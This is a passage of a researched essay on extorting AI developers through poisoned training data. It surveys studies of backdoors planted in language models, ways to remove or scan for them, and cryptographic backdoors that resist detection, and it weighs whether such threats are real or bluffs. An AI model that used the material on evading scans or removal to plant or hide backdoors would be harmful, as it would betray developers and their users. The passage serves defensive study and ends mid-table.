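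These filters all tested the form of a document, not whether its content was correct, so none of them identified poison as such. Filters like these remove a lot of poison only because they remove a lot of all kinds of data. Poison Fountain's code passed a fourth set of filters 93.6% of the time, nearly as often as real code (95.0%), although about two-thirds of the code samples that the team checked by hand contained errors.

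Zhang and colleagues also searched real archives for such material from eight websites that Reddit users had said were serving junk or poison to crawlers. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents of it, from only three of the sites, all run by people who had built the tools themselves. The team then searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from the same archive, for 36 junk pages that Common Crawl had captured from one of the sites, and found one page. Both collections are public, so an attacker can do the same search, but AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect.

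Once the model is released, the attacker can try his trigger on it. If it works, he knows he has something to sell. If it doesn't, he cannot tell whether the crawler missed his pages, a filter removed them, or later training suppressed the effect. The backdoor may also be present but weak. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a backdoor planted with 2,500 documents failed to activate on 98.6% of prompts, even after 32 tries at each. He may also wait months to find out. The web data for JoyAI-LLM Flash ended in October 2025, and the report describing the model appeared in April 2026.

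An extortionist also can't easily practise the attack. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, using the same trigger and the same amount of poison. In their largest model, one succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the other on 3.2%. Making this comparison took enough computers to pretrain dozens of models, which few criminals have.

Someone who has published poisoned data and believes it worked may therefore be wrong. A developer that receives an extortion demand could be dealing with an honest mistake or a bluff.

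### Loss of trust from publicity alone

A criminal who cannot show that his poison worked can still threaten to tell the public about it. Many people have heard that poisoning is easy. In its headline for the 250-document experiments, Anthropic said that a small number of samples could poison "LLMs of any size", although the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and frontier models are much bigger. The trade press repeated the finding in articles such as InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025). A customer who has read only the headlines would have little reason to doubt a criminal who claims to have poisoned a model.

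Belief that poisoning works can also spread without evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that 39.5% of threads on the Reddit forum devoted to Poison Fountain contained claims that the service was effective, while only 16.3% contained doubts. But they knew of no earlier study that had measured what happens to the output of such tools, and they did not train a model on it themselves.

There is much less evidence about how customers would react. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets. Bad publicity can clearly force a company to withdraw a product, but everyone could read Tay's tweets. Meta's decision to pause work with Mercor is a closer comparison in one respect, because it came before anyone had shown that the theft had harmed a model, though Mercor had confirmed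 that the breach took place.

If someone claimed without proof that a model had a hidden backdoor, customers would have no offensive output to look at and no confirmed break-in. The claim would probably do the most damage to a developer whose customers use its model for medical, financial or security work, because they might not accept even a small chance of hidden misbehaviour. A company that sells a chatbot for entertainment might lose almost nothing.

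## What can a developer do instead of paying?

A developer would rationally pay an extortionist no more than the cost of its cheapest alternative. The alternatives range from blocking a phrase, which costs almost nothing, to retraining the model, which could cost a frontier laboratory more than $100 million. Several don't require the secret the extortionist is selling.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Main weakness |
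|---|---|---|
| Block the trigger | The trigger | The backdoor stays in the model |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Nothing | Often fails |
| Edit the model's parameters | The trigger | Tested only on fairly small models |
| Plant and remove a practice backdoor | What the hidden behaviour is | Unreliable if the developer guesses the behaviour wrong |
| Machine unlearning | The poisoned documents | Rarely removes all the poison |
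| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the poison went in | Saves little if the poison is spread through the data |
| Filter the data and retrain | The poisoned documents, or how to recognise most of them | Cost and delay |

### Blocking the trigger

A developer that knows the trigger can check the model's input for it, and remove the phrase or refuse the request. This works immediately and doesn't change the model. Searching for the exact phrase may be enough for many triggers, because the models that Souly and colleagues trained mostly ignored similar phrases. But the check has to cover the web pages, files and emails that the model opens, as well as what the user types.

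Some triggers are grammatical patterns or styles of writing rather than phrases. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies both kinds, including a backdoor that responds to Shakespearean English. A filter strict enough to stop that trigger would also block legitimate prompts, such as a student's question that quotes a scene from *Hamlet*.

A filter also protects only the copies of the model that the developer runs. If the developer has published the model for download, other people's copies still have the backdoor but not the filter.

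Some defences work while the model is answering and don't require the developer to know the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes one called CleanGen, which uses a second model to find and replace suspicious words in the answer. The developer needs a second model it trusts and has to pay for the extra computing on every answer.

### Training the behaviour away

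The best-known evidence that backdoors are hard to remove is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived safety training. Souly and colleagues note that larger models in that study were more likely to keep their backdoors, but also that Hubinger's team did not plant them during pretraining.

In later experiments, too, training without the trigger did not reliably remove backdoors. Kim and colleagues put six backdoors into each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse to help, or insert a secret key into code. At first they worked on about 99% of prompts that contained the trigger. After fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers, they still worked on an average of 69% of such prompts for Gemma and 65% for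 Qwen.

Iwahana and colleagues got similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose backdoors made it answer harmful requests. The backdoors still worked 24% to 88% of the time, depending on the kind of trigger, after the model was fine-tuned on examples of refusals. They worked at least 69% of the time after its parameters were stored at lower precision, which developers often do anyway to save memory.

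Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakens a backdoor. That seems to conflict with this, but they trained for at least 1,700 steps after the poisoning stopped, much longer than a typical round of fine-tuning. A developer could also try training for longer on clean data, though the study didn't establish how long that would take to work.

Knowing the trigger makes fine-tuning more effective. The developer inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and pairs each prompt with a normal answer, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the backdoors' average success rate fell to about 30% in both models. The average is misleading because the insults and refusals almost disappeared (1% or less), while the code backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time. This is probably because the training examples were general instructions, whereas the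 code backdoors appeared only in coding tasks. A developer that knew this could use coding examples and might do much better.

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, changes the model's parameters directly, without further training. It runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and compares the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The average difference gives a "direction" that represents the backdoor. NEEDLE then goes through the middle and later layers in turn and edits each one so that it can no longer add anything in that direction:

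W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

W is a layer's output matrix, b is the backdoor direction, and u is the part of b that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. After the edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the layer contributes nothing along b. Using u matters because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap a good deal. In one test, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusals made harmful answers 14 percentage points more common, while the full method made them about 6 points more common.

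NEEDLE reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5% in Qwen, and removed the code backdoors completely. The models lost less than 1% of their measured ability on average. NEEDLE was least effective against a backdoor that made Qwen refuse harmless requests, which still worked 15.5% of the time because the method is designed to preserve refusals. Kim and colleagues planted all these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to backdoors from poisoned pretraining data.

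If an extortionist reveals a working trigger, the developer can block it immediately and has a good chance of removing the backdoor cheaply.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Two papers from June 2026 suggest that the developer may not need to buy the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second, "dummy" backdoor and then remove it. If a developer suspects that an unknown trigger makes its model answer harmful requests, it chooses its own trigger and trains the model to answer harmful requests when that trigger appears. It then trains the model to refuse those same requests with the trigger still in place. This second round of training also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because the two backdoors use much of the same internal mechanism to switch off refusals.

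They tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three kinds of unknown trigger, using 200 examples to plant the dummy and 200 to remove it. In models that already had a backdoor, the treatment reduced its success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. The Llama and Qwen models remained about as helpful as before, while the Mistral model's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

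The method requires the developer to know what the hidden backdoor does. For example, a dummy backdoor that made the model insult people did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to resist it.

An extortionist has to describe the hidden behaviour to frighten the developer, but the description may be all the developer needs to remove it. He could lie about the behaviour or stay vague, though vagueness would make him less convincing. If he lied, the developer could plant and remove several dummy backdoors with different behaviours. Iwahana and colleagues suggest this, but warn that it would take more computing and might make the model less useful.

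*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect across different behaviours. The study used six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors that switched the language, changed the tone or letter case, or produced a fixed sentence. The team trained each model to ignore one trigger, then checked whether the other backdoors still worked. In the larger Llama model, removing the backdoor for German, or either of the two that changed letter case, also suppressed the one for French. The same amount of training without any triggers had no effect, so the models had not simply forgotten the backdoors through further training.

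Removing one backdoor also affected others planted during pretraining. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor that its makers had planted also removed the other. Removing a backdoor for lower-case text, which Bouger's team had added later, weakened both.

But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after the team had removed the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues point out that all the triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that sort.

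They also measured how training changed each model's internal activations. Removing one backdoor suppressed a second only when doing so changed the activations in much the same way as removing the second directly would have. A developer facing an unknown backdoor can't make this comparison in advance, because it requires knowing the trigger.

Even so, trying costs very little. Bouger and colleagues' removal took 20 training steps, each on 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 84 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs:

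6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the repair in just under three hours, which would cost less than $6 at $2 an hour. For a model 100 times larger, the computing would cost under $600, although nobody has shown that the method works at that size. Most of the expense would be staff time and checking that the repair hadn't damaged the model.

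### Machine unlearning

If the developer knows which documents were poisoned but not how they affect the model, it can try machine unlearning, which is meant to turn the model into roughly what it would have been without those documents, for much less than the cost of retraining. Researchers developed many of these methods for people who want a company to delete their personal data.

Machine unlearning methods have a poor record of removing poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and on the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an old language model. None removed every kind of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. Some methods trained the model further on the clean data, some reversed the training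 steps that the bad examples had caused, and others reset part of the model.

The simplest method, further training on the clean data, repaired obvious damage fairly well. In the worst case, poison had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining from scratch. But the same method usually failed when the poison affected only certain inputs, which gives an extortionist another reason to prefer a backdoor to general damage.

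Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested in simpler models. Poisoned examples move the model's parameters further than the same number of clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more work. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't reverse the change.

The second explanation may be why the 2026 methods did better. They act on the backdoor more directly, by showing the model a trigger and teaching it the right response. They also faced an easier test, because they only had to stop a particular behaviour, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for any remaining influence of the poison.

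Results also depend on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers and found that one method could remove 2,500 mislabelled pictures while keeping the model accurate, but not 5,000. An attacker might also make unlearning harder on purpose. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that someone who contributes training data and later asks for its deletion can choose the data so that unlearning takes much longer. That study covered methods that mathematically guarantee deletion, unlike the ones Pawelczyk and colleagues tested.

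If the developer can work out the trigger from its list of poisoned documents, it would do better to use a method that requires knowing the trigger. Working it out may be easy when the documents all contain the same strange phrase.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer that has a checkpoint from before the poisoning can restart training there and leave out the bad documents. It needs a record of the order of the training data to know when the model was first trained on them. It also needs more than the model's parameters. Souly and colleagues could resume another team's training run exactly, because that team had published its code, its checkpoints and the internal state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters.

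How much a developer saves by retraining from an earlier version of the model depends on which stage of training used the poisoned data. If a contractor poisoned the fine-tuning examples, the pretrained model is clean, and the developer only has to repeat the later stages.

Poison from the web is a different matter, because developers usually shuffle their pretraining data. If *k* poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run, the model will on average meet the first one after this fraction of the run:

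1 / (*k* + 1)

With 250 documents that is 0.4%, so going back to a completely clean checkpoint means repeating almost everything.

The developer might not need to go back that far. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor. If 250 are scattered at random through the training data, the hundredth appears about 40% of the way through. The developer could restart from there, leave out the remaining 150, and save about 40% of the computing. The clean data in the rest of the run should weaken whatever the model had learned from the first 100. This repair is untested, though, and other kinds of backdoor may need fewer documents.

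A company that sells access to a model can also use a simpler kind of rollback, putting the previous version back into service while it investigates. Customers get a somewhat worse model for a few weeks, and the company may lose some sales, but it is under less pressure to meet the extortionist's deadline.

### Filtering the data and retraining

Retraining from scratch is the surest remedy, but only if the developer first removes all the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that if a developer finds only some of it, the rest can put the backdoor back into the new model. Their unlearning method for such cases lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with 5.7% for an earlier method.

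The filter may not need to catch every poisoned document. If an attacker got 250 into the data, catching 150 would leave 100, which was too few for a reliable backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. If the attacker got 5,000 in, the filter would have to catch 98% of them to leave only 100.

For a very large model, the cost of the computing can be estimated from three numbers. Suppose the original run took 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, manages in practice. Then:

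10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $139 million. It would be $104 million at $1.50 and $208 million at $3. A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay rent, but it loses the other work the chips could have done.

This is probably too high for most current models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes Anthropic as adding that many used considerably fewer, and says the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. But a reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more. If a model took a fifth as many operations, retraining it would cost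 about $28 million at the same price per operation.

These sums leave out staff, testing and delay. Repeating a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips. The largest developers have enough chips for this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the computing power of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be at least 2.5% of their combined total. But the developer would have to take those chips off other work, and a month is a long delay when competitors are releasing new models.

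### Which victims have the worst alternatives

The best published cost figure for a smaller business is $75,000 to $500,000, from Sysdig's report on the ransomware program ENCFORGE. Clark explains that this covers several training runs and the engineers who manage them, and that the hardware for a single run costs relatively little. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making the damage look expensive.

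The estimate is also for a model that ransomware has destroyed, whereas a firm with a poisoned model still has its code, settings and most of its data. It can usually repeat the successful training run without the experiments that led to it. If the poison was in a base model from another company, the firm can switch to a different base model and fine-tune that on its own data.

A small firm without backups is worse off. It may have deleted the original base model, or mixed new training examples with old ones and kept no record of where they came from. It then can't tell which data to trust, and may have to rebuild the dataset before it can retrain. Clark describes the same problem for ransomware victims whose training data was on the same machine as their model. For a firm in this position, the full $75,000 to $500,000 is a reasonable guide to the cost.

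Small firms do have one advantage, in that the 2026 removal methods were tested mainly on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the size a small firm is likely to adapt. Kim's and Iwahana's teams both published their code, so a firm with one competent engineer could try the methods in a few days. Many small firms don't have such an engineer, and might find it easier to pay a modest ransom than to hire a consultant.

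A frontier laboratory faces the largest repair bill, but it also has the most ways to avoid it. It normally runs its own models, so it can filter their inputs or restore an older version within hours. It also has checkpoints, records of its training data and researchers who can test several repairs at once. It would retrain only if all of these failed and the backdoor was dangerous enough to justify the expense. The $139 million figure is therefore close to the worst case for computing costs, and the laboratory would probably save much less by paying. A laboratory that publishes its models for download has fewer options, because it can't repair or withdraw the copies that other people already have.

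A data supplier has no model to repair, so most of these remedies are useless to it. It can only check or replace the data. If it records who wrote each example, it can discard everything from a suspected contractor without working out which examples are poisoned. Otherwise it may have to review the whole dataset. If an expert who costs $100 an hour needs ten minutes to check each of 10,000 examples, the review would take about 1,670 hours and cost about $167,000.

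That would make the data safe to sell again, but customers may already have trained models on the old version. The supplier would have to tell them, and they might ask it to pay for repairing their models. They might also take their business elsewhere, as Meta reportedly did after the theft from Mercor. Losing one large customer could cost the supplier far more than checking the data, and a clean dataset might not bring that customer back.

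## How can a developer tell a real threat from a bluff?

A threat is credible if the criminal can carry it out and would do so if the developer refused to pay. The developer needs separate evidence of ability and willingness. A working trigger suggests that the criminal has poisoned the model, but it doesn't show what he will do after a refusal. And a gang known for punishing everyone who refuses may not know how to poison a language model.

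### Would he do it?

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that threats are hard to make believable because the person making one would rather not carry it out. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat takes effort, risks arrest and brings in no money from that victim. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, counts something as a true threat only if the extortionist would be worse off carrying it out than dropping it.

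This description fits a threat to poison future data, because the attacker would do all the work after the developer refuses, but it doesn't fit a threat to leave existing poison in place.

A criminal who has already poisoned the model may also threaten to sell the trigger to someone who would use it. This threat is believable if he has a buyer, because he would profit from the sale. A threat to publish the trigger is weaker, because publication would reveal it to the developer for free.

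An extortionist might still carry out an unprofitable threat to convince later victims that he is serious. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between strategic agents, points out that following through makes later threats more credible and backing down makes them less credible. But following through only helps if later victims find out. Data thieves can publish the files of companies that refuse to pay. If a poisoner sabotaged a developer's next model, the developer might not notice, and other developers would probably never hear about it. If the sabotage failed, the poisoner would appear to have been bluffing.

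Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on reputation. In their model, a gang decides in advance whether to invest in the means of retaliation, and its victims can't be sure whether it has. The only stable outcome is no extortion when there are few potential victims, but when there are many, every stable outcome includes both extortion and some actual violence.

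As a simplified example, suppose the means of retaliation cost $1 million, and each victim would pay $100,000 to a gang it believed. With five victims, the gang could never recover the $1 million, so the victims know it can't retaliate and refuse to pay. With 50 victims, it could collect up to $5 million. But the victims can't all pay without question, because a gang that expected them to would save the $1 million and bluff. So some gangs invest and others bluff, some victims refuse, and some of those who refuse suffer retaliation. Konrad and Skaperdas's later article, *Extortion* (1998), likewise finds that gangs may destroy property even when everyone behaves rationally.

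Poisoned web pages are an investment of this kind. The criminal pays for them before he makes any demand, and his victims can't easily tell whether the pages exist. The same pages might also reach several developers. There are too few frontier laboratories for a criminal to find many victims among them, but a poisoned open model could end up in the products of hundreds of small firms. A criminal who poisons data before making a demand therefore has little trouble showing that he is willing to do harm, but he has difficulty proving that he has poisoned anything.

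### Proof gives away the secret

A poisoner's best proof is the trigger, but that is also what he is trying to sell, and a developer that has seen the trigger work no longer needs to buy it. A kidnapper who sends a photograph of the hostage, or a data thief who publishes a sample of the files, can prove the threat without giving up much.

A criminal who shows the developer a poisoned document also makes the others easier to find. The developer can search its data for the same phrase, website or author, and if it hasn't started training, it may be able to delete everything the search finds. But if the criminal shows nothing, the developer can't tell the threat from a bluff.

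The extortionist could try to demonstrate the backdoor without disclosing the trigger. But if the developer runs the model on its own computers, the developer's logs may record whatever he types, including the trigger. If the model is available for download, he can run it privately and send the developer a transcript, but anyone can fake a transcript.

Revealing only part of the trigger may not protect the rest. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested incomplete triggers on models backdoored by fine-tuning. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters also responded often, especially to three or more of the tokens, while a third model family was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation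 Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate backdoors.

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, by contrast, similar phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, and they note that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact phrase. But even a fragment that doesn't activate the backdoor gives the developer something to search for in its data.

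The criminal's most promising option is to plant several backdoors and reveal one. That would prove he can do it and leave him with others to sell. However, one real backdoor doesn't prove there is a second, so the developer still has to decide whether the criminal is bluffing about the rest. The revealed backdoor may also lead the developer to the others if the criminal published all the poisoned documents on the same sites or through the same accounts.

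Removing the revealed backdoor may also disable some of the hidden ones, as it did in the experiments by Bouger and colleagues. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other kinds, but removing those seldom weakened a fixed-sentence backdoor. The developer therefore can't assume that removing one backdoor has removed them all. The criminal can't be sure that the hidden ones still work either, and if the model isn't public, he may have no way to check.

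### What a scan can find

The developer can also look for backdoors itself. Several new scanning methods appeared in 2026, and they need different things from the developer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned data. The scanner picks out recurring strings and tests whether they affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

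The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found one in five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The researchers judged the insecure-code results with a program that checks code for security flaws, so a developer looking for some other behaviour would need a suitable test for it.

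The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner requires the model files, which a developer normally has.

A model might memorise a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining dataset much less strongly than models memorised those fine-tuning examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of its own and found only weak signs of memorisation.

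Their own method compares the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on other prompts and look for the largest differences. One of their test models produced a quotation from Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter that didn't set off this backdoor still stood out somewhat.

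They tried this on eight backdoored models, using 518 groups of prompts. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the ten most suspicious groups. Random ordering scored about 0.02. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. Ordinary prompts might contain nothing close to a trigger made of three unrelated Latin words.

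A developer may be able to check for poison from a fine-tuning supplier without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares the fine-tuned parameters with those of the original model and measures how strongly the changes affect each word in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some words strongly, so the method uses about five clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. One test model had the trigger "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

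Those models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and the method needs a clean original for comparison, so it would not help if the poison were already in the pretraining data. Khilar also defeated the method by training eight models to hide the signal it looks for, without weakening their backdoors. Someone who publishes a poisoned model for others to download could do the same, but an outsider who only supplies documents couldn't, because he doesn't control how the developer trains the model.

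*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test, is less encouraging. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the person searching knew the hidden behaviour but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour never found the planted trigger, though they found other strings that made the models misbehave. Trying candidate strings one by one did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates.

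Scan results also depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that training on the poisoned data more or less intensely than usual made backdoors much harder to detect. A clean scan is a reason to doubt the threat, but a fairly weak one if the model is large or was poisoned during pretraining.

### Backdoors that no scan could find

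In some cases, no practical scan could succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train its loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor in the model, so that anyone who knows the secret can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

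One version of this backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. The model checks whether the details of the application contain a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Without the key, the bank would have practically no chance of finding an input that set off the backdoor, however long it tested the model from the outside. But it might notice the signature check if it examined the model's parameters.

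A second version stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The dishonest company trains the model normally but tampers with the random numbers used in training. Detecting this would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simple kinds of model, but not for the kind behind a chatbot.

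The signature version would also let an extortionist demonstrate the backdoor as often as he liked without giving away the key. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone who has seen many inputs that set off the backdoor can't make a new one.

Fortunately for developers, both constructions require the attacker to control how the model is built. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because statistical methods for finding such data already existed. Khilar notes that later proofs of undetectability also assume that the attacker constructs the model's parameters.

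Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers who can influence a model only by labelling training examples. Such an attacker labels inputs that match a secret rule with the bad response and other inputs with a normal one, and the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A developer with as many labelled examples could train its own model to learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the developer to learn this way.

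Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers in which the number at one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. When the secret rule combined all 16 numbers in a complicated way, neither side did better than guessing.

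But the developer needs many examples to work out the trigger, and an extortionist would show only a few. Even with 100 triggering examples of the simpler rule, the defender's models were only 51–59% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. So a criminal whose trigger is a subtle pattern, such as a writing style, could show a couple of prompts that work without revealing the whole pattern.

Those first prompts would still help the developer, which can change them a little at a time and see which versions still work. Kaneko also had a program propose likely triggers, then labelled each by whether the backdoored model misbehaved. When the rule required one phrase, or two together, these labels were as useful as perfect ones. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

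Kaneko's proof doesn't cover an attacker who edits the parameters, tampers with the random numbers or designs poisoned inputs around a secret key. A dishonest employee or the publisher of an open model that small firms adapt might be able to do the first two, so a developer should take a threat from either more seriously, even after a clean scan.

### Strings that work on clean models

Even a string that makes the model misbehave does not prove poisoning. People regularly find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules without any tampering with its training. A bluffer could send one and claim it is a planted trigger.

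Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe similar "natural" backdoors in image classifiers, which may mislabel a picture if someone adds a tennis ball or a pair of antlers. *DISTIL* (2025) warns that scanners for image models can mistake such inputs for planted triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, point out that writing "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a clean model answer in Spanish. This behavior is much like a backdoor, but nobody objects to it.

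The most direct way for the developer to check a suspicious string is to search the training data for it. An attacker who planted his poison on the open web can't delete the developer's copy, although Hughes and colleagues assume he would try to delete the evidence. If the string appears in a few hundred documents, each time followed by the bad behaviour, the backdoor is almost certainly real. But the person making the demand may not have planted it. He could have found somebody else's by scanning a public model.

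Another check is to try the string on a version of the model from before the alleged poisoning. A planted trigger should fail there, whereas an ordinary jailbreak will often work on both versions. If the poison is scattered through the pretraining data, an earlier checkpoint from the same run may not help, because the model could have trained on poisoned documents almost from the start. The developer would then have to use an older model, which differs in other ways too. Both versions also need similar safety training, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests will answer them with or without a trigger.

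The model's internal activity may also help. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features activated so reliably on prompts with the trigger that they were good detectors of it, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch.

Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors and jailbreaks suppress refusals in different ways inside a model. They developed a test that measures how sharply a string disrupts the parameters responsible for refusing. They found the planted trigger 42% of the time with this test and never with the two prompt-adjusting methods they also tried.

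Comparing the string with thousands of random ones is simpler but can mislead. Hughes and colleagues found that many of their backdoored models became easy to jailbreak in general, and in one of them the real trigger ranked only in the middle of the strings compared. They suggest that this general weakness is itself a warning sign.

Whatever the string turns out to be, the developer has learned about a real fault in its model and can block the string while it investigates.

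### Empty threats in other kinds of extortion

Bluffing can be profitable. *Empty DDoS Threats* (2016), by the website-protection company Cloudflare, describes a group calling itself the Armada Collective. The group emailed more than 100 of Cloudflare's existing and prospective customers, threatening to flood their sites with traffic unless they paid between 10 and 50 bitcoins. Victims paid more than $100,000, but Cloudflare found no case in which the group had attacked anyone. The emails also reused the same Bitcoin addresses, so the group could not have known who had paid and whom to attack.

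The bluffers had taken their name from a group that carried out real attacks in 2015, so a recipient who searched for the name would have found alarming news reports. News coverage of Poison Foun­tain could help a bluffer too. As Cartwright and colleagues stress in their analysis of ransomware, what matters is how likely the victim thinks the harm is.

Criminals also invent thefts. In February 2024 a group called Mogilevich claimed to have stolen 189 gigabytes of data from Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Epic found no evidence of this, and within days the group admitted it had made the story up.

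In March 2025 the FBI warned that company executives were receiving letters by post, purportedly from BianLian, a real ransomware gang. The senders claimed to have stolen the company's files and demanded $250,000 to $500,000, but the FBI had found no connection between them and the gang. The security company Arctic Wolf reported that at least two of the letters contained a genuine compromised password. Such a password is much like a jailbreak sent to a developer, which is real evidence of a weakness but doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the training data.

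We can't tell from these cases what share of extortion threats are empty, because victims seldom publicise threats, real or empty. But the cases show that bluffers can approach many victims cheaply, so a developer might receive many false claims for each true one.

### Putting the evidence together

The developer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a working string should raise its estimate that the threat is real. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 note in 100 comes from someone who has poisoned the model, that real attackers include a working trigger 90% of the time, and that bluffers manage to include a lookalike, such as a jailbreak, 8% of the time.

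The developer then tries the string on a checkpoint from before the alleged poisoning. The string fails there in 95% of real cases but only 10% of bluffs, because most jailbreaks work on both versions. Finally, the developer searches its training data and finds the string together with the bad behaviour in 90% of the remaining real cases and 1% of the remaining bluffs.

| Out of 10,000 notes | Real | Bluffs | Chance that the threat is real |
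|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
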